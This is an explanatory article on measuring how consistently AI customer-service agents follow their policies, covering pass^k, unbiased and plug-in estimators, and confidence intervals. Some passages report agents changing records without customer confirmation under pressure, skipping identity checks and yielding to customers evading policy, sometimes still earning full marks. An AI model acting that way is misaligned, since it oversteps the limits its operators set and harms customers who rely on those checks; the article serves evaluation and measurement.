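# Estimating how reliably an AI agent follows its policy from a small number of repeated trials

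## Repeated trials and the pass^k metric

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions such as looking up an order, cancelling a booking or paying a refund. A company that uses an agent to serve customers normally also writes it a policy, a document that sets out what the agent may do, what it must refuse and which steps have to come first. An agent with such a policy is called policy-bound. In one widely used test, set in an imaginary online shop, the agent must establish the customer's identity from an email address, or from a name and postcode, even if the customer has already given a user number. Before it changes an order, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes".

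Software enforces part of the policy. For example, if the agent tries to send a refund to a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, the refund tool returns an error. Many other rules have no such check, so the agent follows them only if the language model produces the right words and tool calls in that conversation.

An agent may follow its policy in one trial and break it in the next. A language model samples each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so the same opening message can lead to two different conversations, and customers vary their wording too. Developers can reduce the model's randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but scores still vary between runs at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from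 real software projects. The score from a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass they picked, a difference as large as many of the improvements that developers announce.

Rule-breaking also varies from run to run. *Concordat* (2026) tested a customer-service agent running on Anthropic's Haiku model with customers who resisted giving a clear confirmation. Over three runs, the agent changed records without that confirmation in 13, 9 and 7 tasks. Someone who saw only the first run would have counted almost twice as many violations as someone who saw only the last.

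Some failures recur on almost every trial. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which covers agents that act on behalf of patients, a model that missed a required permission in one scenario usually missed it again on the next attempt. In seven hard scenarios, 52 runs reached every required outcome, but none earned a strict pass. A single run cannot show whether a failure happens one time in ten or every time.

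Evaluators therefore run the agent several times on the same task. A *task* is one fixed test case, consisting of a customer request, a database, a policy and a correct outcome. A *trial* is one run of the agent on a task, which a grader marks as success (1) or failure (0). The number of trials on a task is n, and the number of successes is c. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, n is 10, c is 8 and the observed success rate is 80%. The evaluator wants to know p, the true probability that the agent succeeds on that task in one trial, but can't observe it directly.

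### How τ-bench works

The usual measure of consistency for such agents comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The paper introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a grading procedure) of 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each domain has a written policy, an invented database, and tools that read or change the database. The shop's database has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and the airline's has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

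A second language model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-4, plays the customer. This *simulated user* follows an instruction hidden from the agent and cannot see the agent's tool calls. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

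When the conversation ends, a program checks that the final state of the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed. For Mei Davis, the return of the water bottle must be the only change to the database, and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 must appear in the replies. A trial succeeds only if both conditions hold. The steps the agent takes don't affect the grade, so it may ask its questions in any order and look up any information. This lets the program grade a trial quickly and without human judgment.

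The method depends on each task having exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until they could find no ambiguity, ran every retail task more than 40 times with an older model, and inspected the tasks that the model rarely or never solved. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a later audit that still found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and they used only the other 26.

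Every trial of a task uses the same request, database and rules. Only the wording of the conversation changes, because the two models generate their messages anew each time. Repeated trials therefore measure whether the agent reaches the same correct result however the conversation varies.

### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues proposed *pass^k*, which they pronounce "pass hat k": the probability that k independent trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Independent means that the result of one trial has no influence on the odds of another. For a single task the probability is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. For M tasks, with success probabilities p₁ to p_M,

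pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_M^k) / M.

The older metric *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent trials succeeds, again averaged over tasks:

pass@k = 1 − ((1 − p₁)^k + (1 − p₂)^k + … + (1 − p_M)^k) / M.

At k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the average success rate, but they diverge as k grows. For a task with p = 0.8, pass^3 is 51% and pass@3 is 99%, while pass^8 is 17% and pass@8 is above 99.99%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes pass^k as falling to 0% by k = 10. That is roughly true for a middling agent, such as the guide's example with 75% success per trial, for which pass^10 is about 6%. For an agent with 99% success per trial, pass^10 is still about 90%.

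Papers often report pass^k as the share of tasks on which all k trials passed, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) does. This share estimates the probability defined above when the evaluator ran exactly k trials per task. Other formulas apply when the number of trials, n, is larger than k.

Which metric suits an agent depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Programmers use pass@k because automatic tests can find one working program among many broken ones, and the broken ones waste only computing time. Customer service has no such filter, and a second attempt does not undo a refund sent to the wrong card. Anthropic recommends pass^k where users expect reliable behaviour every time, and pass@k for tools where one success is enough. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose work a person reviews from agents whose output is final. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks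 and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working without review.

The metric pass^8 gives the chance that eight customers who bring the same request all get the right outcome. Each customer meets the agent once, so the risk to any one of them is the failure rate f = 1 − p. Unlike the average success rate, pass^8 distinguishes an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others from one that succeeds half the time on every task. Both average 50%, but the first has a pass^8 of 50% and the second has a pass^8 of 0.4%.

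pass@k still has a diagnostic use here. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) puts it, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce but does not produce consistently.

### The first results

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models, with at least three trials per task. The best, OpenAI's gpt-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%, meaning that its average chance of succeeding in all eight trials of the same task was less than one in four.

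Agents have improved a good deal since those 2024 figures. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran sixteen systems three times each on 555 business tasks. The leader, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.53% per trial and passed 434 tasks all three times, a pass^3 of 78.20%. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the tasks and the value of k differ. But there is still a gap between success on a single trial and success on every trial. Rabanser and colleagues ran fifteen models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task and found that success on a given task still varied a good deal between runs, even for the most recent models.

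### Task success and compliance

A τ-bench score measures more than how often an agent obeys its policy. Yao and colleagues examined one trial of gpt-4o on each of the 115 retail tasks and found 40 failures. Four came from faulty instructions to the simulated user. Of the other 36, 55% came from wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a long stock list or miscalculating a price, and 19% from completing only part of a request. Another 25%, about nine trials, came from wrong decisions, in which the agent misapplied the shop's rules or procedures.

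Deleting the policy from the agent's instructions lowered gpt-4o's retail success only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there seem to have needed common sense rather than the policy. The airline's rules on baggage and cancellation are harder to guess, and success there fell by 22.4 percentage points.

A trial can also pass even though the agent broke a rule. If the agent issues a return without asking for confirmation, and the customer did want the return, the database still ends up correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 by calling a full reward a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for a successful trial. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that no part of the retail grade in τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity at the right point or obtained a valid confirmation. In the paper's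 audit of 1,368 retail trials, two received full marks although the agent had changed an address without first asking.

How often an agent earns full reward despite breaking a rule depends heavily on the customers and on which rules count. In the first *Concordat* run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full reward. With cooperative customers, the same agent never broke the confirmation rule. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, used a language model to check τ²-bench conversations against every rule in the agent's instructions. Among 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. By far the most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which harms nobody. The researchers also found seven cases of a more serious violation, skipping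 the identity check, in the conversations of another model, o4-mini.

The pass rate can also greatly understate how well agents comply with prohibitions. Banerjee and colleagues scored prohibitions separately from the rest of the task. These covered forbidden tools, records that must stay unchanged, and other customers' identifiers. In 2,640 trials on tasks with such prohibitions, 91.2% broke none of them, but only 66.8% completed the whole task correctly, so most failures did not involve breaking a prohibition.

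Estimating compliance alone therefore requires grading violations. A program can find some violations in the record of a trial, such as a call to a forbidden tool. Others require a human or model to read the conversation and judge it. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for four things in τ-bench conversations: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, so a compliance score makes sense only next to a success rate.

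Once each trial is marked this way, the same formula applies as before. A trial succeeds if it contains no violation, f becomes the violation rate, and the probability of k clean trials in a row on one task is (1 − f)^k. If the violation rate is 5%, the probability of eight clean trials in a row is 66%.

### The statistical vocabulary

A trial with two possible results and a fixed probability of success p, such as a coin toss, is a *Bernoulli trial*. The number of successes in n independent Bernoulli trials with the same p is a *binomial count*, and a standard formula gives the probability of each possible count. An agent with a true p of 0.8 has a 30% chance of scoring exactly 8 out of 10 and a 12% chance of scoring 6 or fewer. It also has an 11% chance of scoring a perfect 10, even though it fails one customer in five on average.

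The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repeated experiments and the true value. The observed rate c/n is an unbiased estimate of p because its errors average to zero. Raising c/n to the power k, however, gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a success rate p estimated from n trials, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or nearly 13 percentage points when p = 0.8 and n = 10. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

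A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a method that, over repeated experiments, captures the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. It matters most when the runs show no violations. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 840 runs of two versions of GPT-5.6, at a low and a maximum setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The agent never used the forbidden tool. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that the violation rates at the two settings differ by at most 4.30 percentage points on one version of the model and 6.38 on the other, which had fewer runs, but it does not claim that the settings are equally safe.

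## Calculating pass^k from a handful of trials

Because p is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass^k from the results of n trials. They use two different formulas for this. If an agent succeeded in 8 of 10 trials of a task, one formula gives an estimated pass^8 of 2.2% and the other gives 16.8%.

### The unbiased estimate

One way to estimate pass^8 from the ten results is to find the fraction of all possible groups of eight trials that contain only successes. There are C(10, 8) = 45 ways to choose eight trials from ten. Each group leaves out two trials, so only the group that leaves out both failed trials contains no failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or about 2.2%.

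In general, c successes contain C(c, k) groups of size k, so the estimate for a task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If c is smaller than k, every group of k includes a failure and the estimate is zero. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages the estimates for all the tasks. Yao and colleagues published this formula with the metric, along with the matching formula for pass@k, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which researchers at OpenAI had introduced in 2021 for testing programs written by language models.

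The estimate is unbiased because any group of eight trials chosen before the agent runs has probability p^8 of all succeeding. The estimate is the fraction of the 45 possible groups in which all eight trials succeed, so over many experiments it averages p^8. The groups share most of their trials, but this affects only how widely the estimate scatters.

A calculation confirms this for an agent with p = 0.8. The agent scores 10 out of 10 in 10.7% of experiments, and the estimate is 100%. It scores 9 in 26.8%, which gives an estimate of 20%, and 8 in 30.2%, which gives 2.2%. In all other experiments the estimate is zero. The average of these estimates, weighted by how often they occur, is exactly 0.8^8, or about 16.8%.

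The argument assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays the same, so evaluators have to design their tests to meet these assumptions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test system for agents that handle business requests. Thinkingbox resets the database and opens a separate tool session for each trial, so a record changed in one trial cannot affect the next. An outage could still make several trials fail together, because the benchmark counts a trial that ends in a system error as a failure.

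The formula also requires n to be at least k, because with fewer trials there are no groups of k to count. No other unbiased formula works in that case either. If an evaluator assigns an estimate to each possible value of c, the long-run average of those estimates is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. When k is larger than n, that polynomial cannot equal p^k for every value of p. Ten trials can therefore give an unbiased estimate of pass^10 but not of pass^11. Similar reasoning shows that C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the only unbiased formula that uses only the number of successes. An evaluator who wants an estimate that varies less has to accept some bias.

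When n equals k, there is only one group of k trials, so the estimate for a task is either 0 or 1. An agent that passes four trials out of five gets the same estimate of pass^5 as an agent that fails all five. Averaging these estimates over a benchmark gives the share of tasks on which every trial passed. That share is an unbiased estimate of pass^k for the benchmark, but it gives almost no information about any one task.

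### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The other formula raises the observed success rate to the power k:

(c / n)^k.

The plug-in estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, which replaces p in the definition with the observed success rate, c/n. For 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 8, it is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The estimate is positive whenever the agent has succeeded at least once, and an evaluator can calculate it for any k, including values larger than n.

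The plug-in estimate is too high on average, because raising the observed rate to a high power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. Suppose an agent with p = 0.8 scores 7 out of 10 in one experiment and 9 out of 10 in another. The observed rates average 0.8, but 0.7^8 is 5.8% and 0.9^8 is 43.0%, and these average 24.4%, well above the true 16.8%. A curve that bends upward in this way is called *convex*. By Jensen's inequality, any chance variation in the input of a convex function raises the average of its output, so the plug-in estimate is too high on average for every k above 1 and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

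The plug-in estimate's bias is large when trials are few. For example, an agent with p = 0.8 has a true pass^5 of 32.8%. If we run five trials, the agent passes all five in 32.8% of experiments, and both formulas then give 100%. It passes exactly four in another 41.0% of experiments, where the unbiased estimate is zero and the plug-in estimate is 32.8%. Averaged over all outcomes, including three or fewer passes, the plug-in estimate is 47.8%, about 15 percentage points too high.

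*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, by Mirco Milletarì and Tuhin Kundu of Microsoft, explains the same bias in terms of drawing lots. If you write the ten results on slips of paper and draw eight at random, the unbiased estimate is the chance that all eight are successes when you don't put any slip back. The plug-in estimate is the same chance when you put each slip back before the next draw. Putting slips back lets the same successful trial count several times, but, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, reusing an old result can't substitute for running a new trial.

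Their exact formula for the plug-in estimate's average adds up p^j over every possible number j of different trials among the k draws, weighting each term by the probability of that number. With ten trials and eight draws, the chance that no trial is repeated is only 1.8%, and the draws include between five and six different trials on average. For an agent with p = 0.8, the plug-in estimate of pass^8 therefore averages 28.7%, which is close to the chance of five or six successes in a row.

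To a first approximation, the plug-in estimate exceeds the true pass^k by a proportion of

k(k − 1)(1 − p) / (2np).

For the values in the running example this gives 70%, and the exact figure is 71%. The bias grows roughly with the square of k and shrinks in proportion to n. Plug-in scores from different numbers of trials are therefore not comparable. For an agent with p = 0.8, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 averages 47.8% from five trials and 40.6% from ten, so the same agent looks less reliable when it is tested with more trials.

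The plug-in formula for pass@k is biased in the opposite direction. The tutorial *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) explains that the formula treats the draws as independent when they are not, and so underestimates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An evaluator who uses plug-in formulas for both metrics will on average overestimate an agent's consistency and underestimate how much retries help.

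*Pass@k vs Pass^k*, a tutorial on agent reliability, uses the subset formula for pass@k but (c/n)^k for pass^k. A developer who follows it will get an unbiased estimate of pass@k and an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. The pass^k function in scorio, a library for evaluating language models, instead returns the chance that k different trials, picked at random from those run, are all correct. Its documentation notes that this metric is also called G-Pass@k. Two teams using these different formulas could report values of pass^8 for the same ten results that differ by a factor of more than seven.

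### How much the unbiased estimate varies

An unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one experiment. Its variance, the square of its standard error, measures how far. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance by asking how many trials two groups have in common. Written with the symbols used here, their formula is

The variance is the sum, for r from 1 to k, of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)).

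Here n is the number of trials, p is the true success probability, and r is the number of trials that two groups of size k share. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that two such groups, each chosen at random from the n trials, share exactly r trials. It is zero for impossible values of r.

The last bracket is the covariance between the results of two groups of k trials that share r trials, a measure of how much those results vary together. The two groups contain 2k − r different trials, so the probability that every trial in both succeeds is p^(2k − r). If the groups shared no trials, the probability would be p^(2k). The covariance is the difference between these two probabilities. It appears in the formula because the variance of an average is the average covariance over all pairs of its terms.

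In the running example, two groups of eight out of ten trials must share at least six. Of the 45 equally likely groups, 28 share six trials with a given group, 16 share seven, and 1 is the same group and shares all eight. If p is 0.8 and r is the number of shared trials, the average of p^(16 − r) over these 45 groups is 0.1183. Subtracting 0.8^16, which is 0.0281, leaves a variance of 0.0901. The standard error is therefore 30 percentage points, which makes the estimate of 2.2% nearly worthless for this one task.

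In practice, p is unknown, so evaluators estimate the standard error by using c/n in its place. This fails when the agent passes every trial or none. If it passes all ten, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, as if ten passes proved that the agent never fails. Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading the zero that way.

Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula gives the variance of the unbiased pass@k estimate, so results about one metric carry over to the other. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on models that generate text by diffusion, used this variance to choose how many programs to generate per problem. It assumed that every problem had the value of p that makes the variance largest. On MBPP, a set of 974 programming problems, the worst-case margin of error was at most 2.0 percentage points, and the paper recommended setting n to between two and four times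 k.

That advice depends on having hundreds of tasks. By the same formula, ten trials with k = 5, which satisfies the rule, give a worst-case standard error of about 33 percentage points for a single task. Averaging over 974 tasks reduces it to about one point. A company that wants to know whether its agent handles one particular type of refund safely can't reduce the error this way.

Milletarì and Kundu cite two anonymous manuscripts from about the same time that address the same problem, "Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts" and "Are agent reliability rankings real? a statistical treatment of the pass^k metric", both submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027. They say both manuscripts contain related results on the exact uncertainty of these estimates from small samples, but neither works out how that uncertainty carries over from single tasks to groups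 of tasks and whole benchmarks.

### Which estimate is closer to the truth

The *mean squared error* of an estimate is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Its square root can serve as the typical error of the estimate in percentage points. The table gives this typical error for one task with ten trials and k = 8, calculated from the binomial distribution.

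| True p | True pass^8 | Average plug-in estimate | Typical error, unbiased | Typical error, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 0.80 | 16.8% | 28.7% | 30.0 points | 31.3 points |
| 0.90 | 43.0% | 55.1% | 42.3 points | 37.0 points |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 74.8% | 41.4 points | 32.8 points |

Which formula is more accurate depends on the agent's success rate, p. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the unbiased estimate is almost always zero, which is close to the truth, while the plug-in estimate is too high by a factor of six on average. The plug-in estimate is more accurate when p is 0.9 or higher, because it falls less sharply after a failure, which more than makes up for its bias. After one failure in ten trials, the unbiased estimate drops from 100% to 20%, and the plug-in estimate drops to 43.0%. After two failures, they are 2.2% and 16.8%.

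A lower standard error does not by itself make an estimate better. As Milletarì and Kundu note, the plug-in's standard error measures its variation around its own average, which differs from the true value. At p = 0.9, the plug-in's standard error is 34.9 points, against 42.3 for the unbiased estimate, but the plug-in averages 55.1% when the true value is 43.0%.

The unbiased estimate becomes more accurate than the plug-in when an evaluator averages over enough tasks. Chance errors on different tasks partly cancel, so the variance of the average falls as the number of tasks rises. The plug-in's bias is in the same direction on every task, so it doesn't cancel. With ten trials per task, k = 8 and p = 0.9 on every task, the plug-in is more accurate for up to three tasks, and the unbiased estimate is more accurate for four or more. With 50 such tasks, the number in τ-bench's airline domain,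 the typical error is 6.0 points for the unbiased estimate and 13.1 points for the plug-in.

Unbiased formulas are also attractive in training, because a training run adds up many noisy estimates. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives low-variance unbiased estimates of pass@k and of its gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust the model. The method trains a model to produce at least one good attempt in a set, instead of rewarding each attempt separately.

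A biased estimate can be better when the question concerns only one or a few tasks, the agent usually succeeds, and n is barely larger than k. A report that uses one should also give the number of trials, because the bias depends on it. The unbiased formula is the safer default for a score averaged over dozens of tasks.

Other biased estimates are better than the plug-in. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, uses empirical Bayes for benchmarks with few samples per task. The evaluator estimates the distribution of success probabilities across all the tasks, then combines it with the results on each task. If most tasks on a benchmark have p near 0.8, for example, a task with ten passes out of ten gets an estimate below 100%, because luck probably explains part of the perfect score. The estimates depend on the assumed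 shape of the distribution, which the evaluator can check only loosely with a few trials per task.

Whichever estimate an evaluator chooses, pass^k has to be computed for each task before averaging across tasks. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 46.28% of its trials on Thinkingbox's benchmark. Raising that overall average to the power 20 would give a pass^20 of about 0.00002%, which is clearly too low for a model that passed some tasks on all 20 trials. Averaging first understates reliability because it treats every task as equally hard.

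### The same trials, two published answers

The choice of formula matters in the Thinkingbox benchmark, where Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks and reported pass^20, so n and k are equal. They acknowledged that the plug-in estimate is biased and that an unbiased formula exists. They still chose the plug-in because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on hard tasks.

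The published pass^20 for GPT-5.2 is 11.75%. The same table lists 44 tasks that the model passed on all 20 trials. Since n equals k, the unbiased estimate is 44 out of 507, or 8.7%. The 3.1-percentage-point difference comes entirely from tasks that the model failed at least once. In the plug-in estimate, a task with 19 successes in 20 trials adds 0.95^20, or 36% of what a perfect task adds, and a task with 18 successes adds 12%. Because the 8.7% figure is unbiased, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the plug-in's bias on this benchmark. The published figure is about a third higher than the unbiased estimate.

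Other models show gaps of different sizes. In the table below, the third column is arithmetic from the published counts.

| Model | Tasks passed on all 20 trials | Unbiased pass^20 | Published plug-in pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 68 | 13.4% | 17.60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 13.8% | 15.53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.7% | 11.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 2.8% | 4.75% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 16 | 3.2% | 4.60% |
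| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.72% |

The choice of formula changes the order of some models. Kimi-K3 is about two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the plug-in estimate and slightly behind it on the unbiased one. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 also change places. In both pairs the models differ by only two perfect tasks, so the data do not establish either order. But Kimi-K3's lead on the plug-in estimate comes from tasks on which it nearly always succeeded, and a user who needs 20 successes in a row would not count those as passes.

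Grok-4.3 shows why Li and colleagues chose the plug-in. It never passed a task on all 20 trials, so its unbiased score is zero, like those of much weaker models. The plug-in gives it 0.72%, which separates it slightly from them, but that separation comes from the plug-in's bias. Evaluators who want to tell weak models apart can choose a smaller k instead. For a task with 15 successes in 20 trials, the unbiased estimate is zero for pass^20 but 19.4% for pass^5, fairly close to the plug-in's 23.7%.

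One row of the published table seems to use a different formula from the rest. Claude Opus 5's reported pass^20 of 47.53% is exactly the share of tasks it passed on every trial, 241 out of 507. It passed another 160 tasks on some trials but not all, and these would almost certainly have made a plug-in estimate higher. GPT-6 Astra, in second place with 46.89%, passed 231 tasks on every trial, or 45.6%, so its figure does include the plug-in's upward bias. On the unbiased measure, the gap between the two models is about 2.0 points instead of the published 0.6.

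## Confidence intervals for a single task

After 8 successes in 10 trials, the two estimates of pass^8 are 2.2% and 16.8%. Both need a confidence interval, because agents with very different values of p can score 8 out of 10. The easiest approach is to calculate an interval for p and convert it into one for pass^8.

### The textbook interval

Most introductory textbooks teach the *Wald interval*, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the standard error is 0.126, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, even though a success rate cannot exceed 1. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1.

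The *coverage* of an interval method is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true p. A 95% method should have coverage of about 95%. An agent with p = 0.9 passes all ten trials in 34.9% of experiments. In those experiments the Wald interval has zero width and misses 0.9, so its coverage for this agent is only 65%.

More trials do not reliably fix the problem. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the exact coverage for many combinations of n and p. At p = 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40. At p = 0.005, as for a rule that an agent breaks once in 200 conversations, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one violation, about 15% of the total, because their interval just reaches 0.005 with 591 trials and ends just below it with 592.

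Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5 or 10. An evaluator cannot check that condition without knowing p, and the case of 40 trials at p = 0.5 easily meets it.

Researchers still use Wald intervals for agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares a model before and after further training, applies approximate Wald intervals to each task's change in pass rate, and finds significant changes on 164 of 507 tasks. Suppose the original model passes 16 of 20 trials on a task and the retrained one passes all 20. The Wald interval for the improvement runs from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, which excludes zero. But if the two models were equally reliable, four failures in 40 trials would all come from the same model 11% of the time.

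### Wilson, Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson

The *Wilson interval* keeps the figure of 1.96 standard errors but calculates the standard error differently. For each candidate value of p, it uses the standard error that an agent with that p would have, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps the candidate if c/n lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends:

[c + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(c(n − c)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84).

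For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval is 0.49 to 0.94. If p = 0.49, the standard error is 0.158, and 1.96 times that is 0.31, the distance from 0.49 to the observed rate of 0.80.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end, 0.44, is the value of p at which an agent would score 8 or more out of 10 only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, 0.97, is the value at which the agent would score 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Statistical software computes both with a standard function.

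The *Jeffreys interval* comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about p with a probability distribution. The analyst chooses a *prior* distribution before seeing the results, then uses the results to update it to a *posterior* distribution. The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The update adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. The Jeffreys prior sets both parameters to ½, which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the posterior is Beta(8.5, 2.5), and cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves an interval of 0.50 to 0.96. If every trial succeeds, the method sets the upper end to 1.

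| Method | Interval for p after 8 of 10 | Interval for p after 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 1 |

The next table gives each method's exact coverage with ten trials, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True p | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
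|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 89.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.80 | 88.6% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.90 | 65.0% | 93.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.95 | 40.0% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 99.6% |

No method can have exactly 95% coverage at every p, because ten trials have only eleven possible results. Clopper-Pearson coverage is at least 95% for every p and n, but its intervals are wider as a result. Brown and colleagues called it "wastefully conservative" and recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials. For more than 40, they preferred a simpler method that adds about two successes and two failures, then applies the Wald formula.

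Several statisticians disagreed in comments printed with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, and pointed to newer exact intervals that keep the guarantee but are shorter than Clopper-Pearson's. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a 95% interval should cover about 95% of the time.

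There is a strong case for guaranteed coverage when claiming that an agent is safe, because a lower end above the true p makes the agent look safer than it is. An agent with p = 0.75 passes all ten trials 5.6% of the time, and the Jeffreys lower end of 0.78 is then too high. Clopper-Pearson limits the chance of this error to 2.5%. In the table, coverage also falls to 90% or 91% for Wilson at p = 0.95 and above, and to 90.4% for Jeffreys at p = 0.99. Those misses come from upper ends that are too low, so they understate the agent's reliability. Brown and colleagues proposed a modified Jeffreys interval that is wider after a perfect or nearly perfect record. For 10 out of 10, its lower end is 0.69, the same as Clopper-Pearson's.

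### From p to pass^k

Because p^k increases with p, raising both ends of a confidence interval for p to the power k gives an interval for pass^k with exactly the same coverage. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval for pass^8 runs from 0.444^8, about 0.2%, to 0.975^8, about 82%. The Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 63%, and the Jeffreys interval from 0.4% to 70%.

So two failures in ten trials are compatible with an agent that almost never handles eight customers in a row without failing, and with one that usually does. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the unbiased estimate of 2.2% gives a worse interval, from −57% to 61%.

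The same ten results give a precise estimate of pass@8, the probability that the agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts. Converting the ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives a range from 99.1% to almost exactly 100%. The probability of eight successes in a row varies far more as p goes from 0.44 to 0.97.

The conversion works for any k, including values above the number of trials, for which no unbiased estimate exists. It still assumes that trials are independent and p is constant, and the error from violating these assumptions grows with k.

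### A perfect record

Evaluators often run three to five trials per task and treat a task as solved if the agent passes every time. If the agent passes 5 out of 5 trials, both estimates of pass^5 are 100%.

The upper limit for p after a perfect record is always 1, so only the lower limit needs calculating. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side, which gives a *one-sided* bound. The bound is the value of p at which the agent would pass all five trials only 5% of the time:

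p^5 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) = 0.55.

An agent that fails 45% of its customers can therefore produce this perfect record by luck in about one of every twenty experiments. Its pass^8 is 0.55^8, or about 0.8%.

After n passes in n trials, the lower bound on pass^k is 0.05^(k/n). When k equals n, the bound is 5% regardless of n, so even 100 straight passes support only the claim that pass^100 is at least 5%. A perfect record is strong evidence of a high pass^k only when n is many times larger than k. For example, it takes 228 straight passes to put the lower bound on pass^8 above 90%.

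On benchmarks with many tasks, an agent will often pass every trial of some tasks by luck. With p = 0.8 on each of 50 tasks, it would pass all five trials on about 16 of them. If a developer marked those 16 as solved, the agent would still fail about one in five later trials on them.

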